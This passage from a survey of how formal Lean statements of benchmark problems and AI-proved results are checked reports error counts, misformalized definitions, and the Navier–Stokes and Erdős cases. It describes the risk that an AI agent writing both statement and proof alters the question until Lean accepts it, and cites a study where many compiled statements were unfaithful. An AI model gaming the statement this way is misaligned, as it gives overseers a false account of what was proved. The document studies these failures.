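In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five benchmarks, including miniF2F. Counting all published variants, the benchmarks contain about 10,000 statements. The checks produced 4,833 findings, most of them warnings about possible traps, such as division by a number that could be zero (1,518) or subtraction that stops at zero (796). Many of the warnings are harmless, and a problem that appears in several variants can be counted several times.

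The program could certify a fault for 398 of the findings. About half of these appear to come from a single benchmark whose files contain axioms, which are claims that Lean accepts without proof. The program found a counterexample to the statement in 79 cases. The checks can't determine whether a statement matches the English problem, so these figures don't show how many statements have the wrong meaning.

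The certified faults include eight in each of the two corrected versions of miniF2F, three of them demonstrated by counterexamples. Ospanov and colleagues supplied a proof for every corrected statement, which is hard to reconcile with these counterexamples because a statement with a counterexample has no proof. Perhaps the two groups examined different releases.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked language models to look for six types of errors of meaning in 92 labeled problems. GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. A model used this way can slightly shorten a human reviewer's list of items to check, but it can't replace the reviewer.

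#### Errors in a collection of open problems

The collection that *Formal Conjectures* describes is a harder test of reviewing, because it contains 1,642 open problems among its 7,559 statements. For an open problem, nobody has a proof that might expose a mistake. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly tries to prove or refute the statements. Contributors have fixed 291 wrong statements so far:

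| Kind of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting the text | 140 | Omitting a condition that the text states |
| Misunderstanding Lean's types or operations | 103 | Forgetting that the natural numbers include 0 |
| Missing an unstated convention | 23 | The source meant only sufficiently large numbers |
| Repeating an error in how a source reports the problem | 15 | "Equal to" where the original had "at most" |
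| Misplacing brackets or similar | 9 | Closing a bracket too late |
| Formalizing a mathematically wrong source | 1 | The source's own claim was not what its author intended |

One error in the second row was in a definition of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. Lean treats a polynomial as having infinitely many coefficients, all zero beyond some point. Zero is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition.

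Authors working separately would probably disagree about many of the 140 misrepresentations, since the others may notice a condition that one author overlooks. Disagreement is less certain for the 103 errors about Lean, because authors who all use Lean may forget the same convention. The 16 errors already in the source would appear in every version if all the authors worked from the same faulty source.

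These are only the errors that somebody found. A later audit of 100 statements from the collection, all about settled results or basic tests, found that at least 14 did not match their source, even after expert review. Seven of these were at least as hard as the original problem, four were impossible to prove and three were too weak, so few of the errors would have led to a false success.

The error rate probably depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests language models on conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, argues that such conjectures are relatively safe to formalize. They involve only whole numbers and simple operations, whereas a statement in advanced geometry may depend on a long chain of definitions.

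#### A proof of the wrong strength

Boris Alexeev used an AI system called Aristotle to prove a Lean statement of Erdős Problem 124 from Google DeepMind's collection. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the result as a trivial proof of a weaker problem than the one Erdős intended. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the statement contained an unintended extra assumption, but the proof didn't use it.

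Both accounts may be right. The extra assumption can be harmless while the problem in the Lean file is still easier than Erdős's. If someone had also written a stronger version, the system's failure to prove it would have suggested that the two versions were different problems.

### Who should write the definitions

If an AI system writes the statement as well as the proof, it can change the question while trying to get Lean to accept the file. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, an agent that received Lean's error messages wrote code that Lean accepted for 87.2% of 227 textbook statements, but two judging models considered only 57.7% of the 227 faithful. Human reviewers checked all 67 statements that Lean accepted and the judges rejected, and confirmed that 54 were wrong. Lean's feedback was the main reason the agent's code compiled so often, but the judges rejected nearly half of the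 extra statements that compiled with that feedback.

In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) had Claude Code prove Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a graduate-level result in geometry, in Lean. To avoid this risk, they wrote the main statement by hand using only definitions already in Mathlib, so the agent could not invent a definition that made the theorem trivially true. The agent finished the proof in nine working days.

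One of the two researchers then reviewed the code as a possible contribution to Mathlib. The agent was weakest at definitions. It had written 62 of its own, and the reviewer considered only one well designed. Some were too narrow to reuse, and one merely gave a new name to "n is less than the dimension of X". After two weeks of revisions based on the review, the agent's theorem statements had improved but its definitions had not.

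This is limited evidence about misreadings, because it comes from one project and the reviewer judged whether the definitions would be useful to other people, not whether they were mathematically wrong. A poor definition inside a proof also can't make the final theorem wrong, because the kernel checks the proof against the main statement. But a definition that the main statement depends on can change what the theorem means. An organizer should therefore have people write those definitions, or take them from Mathlib, and let the agent write its own definitions inside the proof.

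Using a second model to review the statement is only a partial safeguard. *M2F* (2026), which describes a system for formalizing textbooks, lets models sort statements for review but relies on people to approve them, because the reviewing models may share the formalizer's weaknesses. People checked every statement that the system later had to prove and found nothing to correct, but the project kept no separate record of each check, so outsiders can't tell how thorough the checks were.

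### How people checked some recent results

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced an AI proof about the equations that describe how fluids move. The prize problem asks whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. Its official statement lists four alternatives. A and B mean the flow always stays smooth, and C and D mean it can break down. OpenAI gave different alternatives to different groups of AI agents. One group of about 10,000 agents found a proof of C, which also established D, 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean.

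The four alternatives show why it matters which version a system has proved. In A and B no outside force acts on the fluid, whereas C and D allow one. The claim that a flow can break down without any force is therefore stronger than C. The proof of C meets the official terms of the problem, but it leaves open what happens to a fluid with no force acting on it.

OpenAI's announcement does not explain how anyone checked the Lean statement. *Formal Conjectures* reports that OpenAI used the statement already in Google DeepMind's collection and changed only technical details such as notation. People outside OpenAI had therefore written the statement before the proof existed, so the system could not adjust the statement to suit its proof. The collection's existing statements were also used to confirm two other results from 2026, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra and a solution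 to the Hopf problem about the six-dimensional sphere.

An earlier attempt shows the value of a reviewed statement. In January 2026, members of the Lean community's chat forum discussed a claimed proof of the Navier–Stokes problem. Tomas Skrivan (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026) traced its formal statement to a collection that he remembered as mostly written by AI and full of problems. He thought the statement was wrong and pointed out that it described a solution using a real number T. If T is the time when the solution ends, the statement may require the flow to stay smooth only until then, which is much easier to prove. Comparing this statement with a separately written one would probably have revealed the difference.

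None of these accounts mentions such a comparison. Google DeepMind encourages contributors to its collection to add alternative formalizations of the same claim, for instance when the wording is ambiguous, but this differs from having authors write versions without seeing each other's work. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities also relied on a single, carefully read definition.

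In autumn 2026, AI systems also proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory and the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, and disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. For these three results, there is no readily available record of how people checked the formal statement or of a second, separately written statement. Experts may well have checked the statements without publishing an account.

For Yang–Mills theory, some material for a comparison already existed. *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026), published in March, contains a Lean version of a standard list of axioms for quantum field theories and a proof that the simplest theory satisfies them. Someone could test whether the axioms in OpenAI's Lean file are equivalent to these, but there is no sign that anyone has.

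Sometimes people can check a result without relying on the formal statement. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports that a model settled nine open conjectures, with a Lean proof for each. Its appendix also works through several counterexamples in full so that readers can check them by hand against the original conjecture. This works best when the conjecture is false and has a small counterexample. A proof that something holds in every case can rarely be checked this way.
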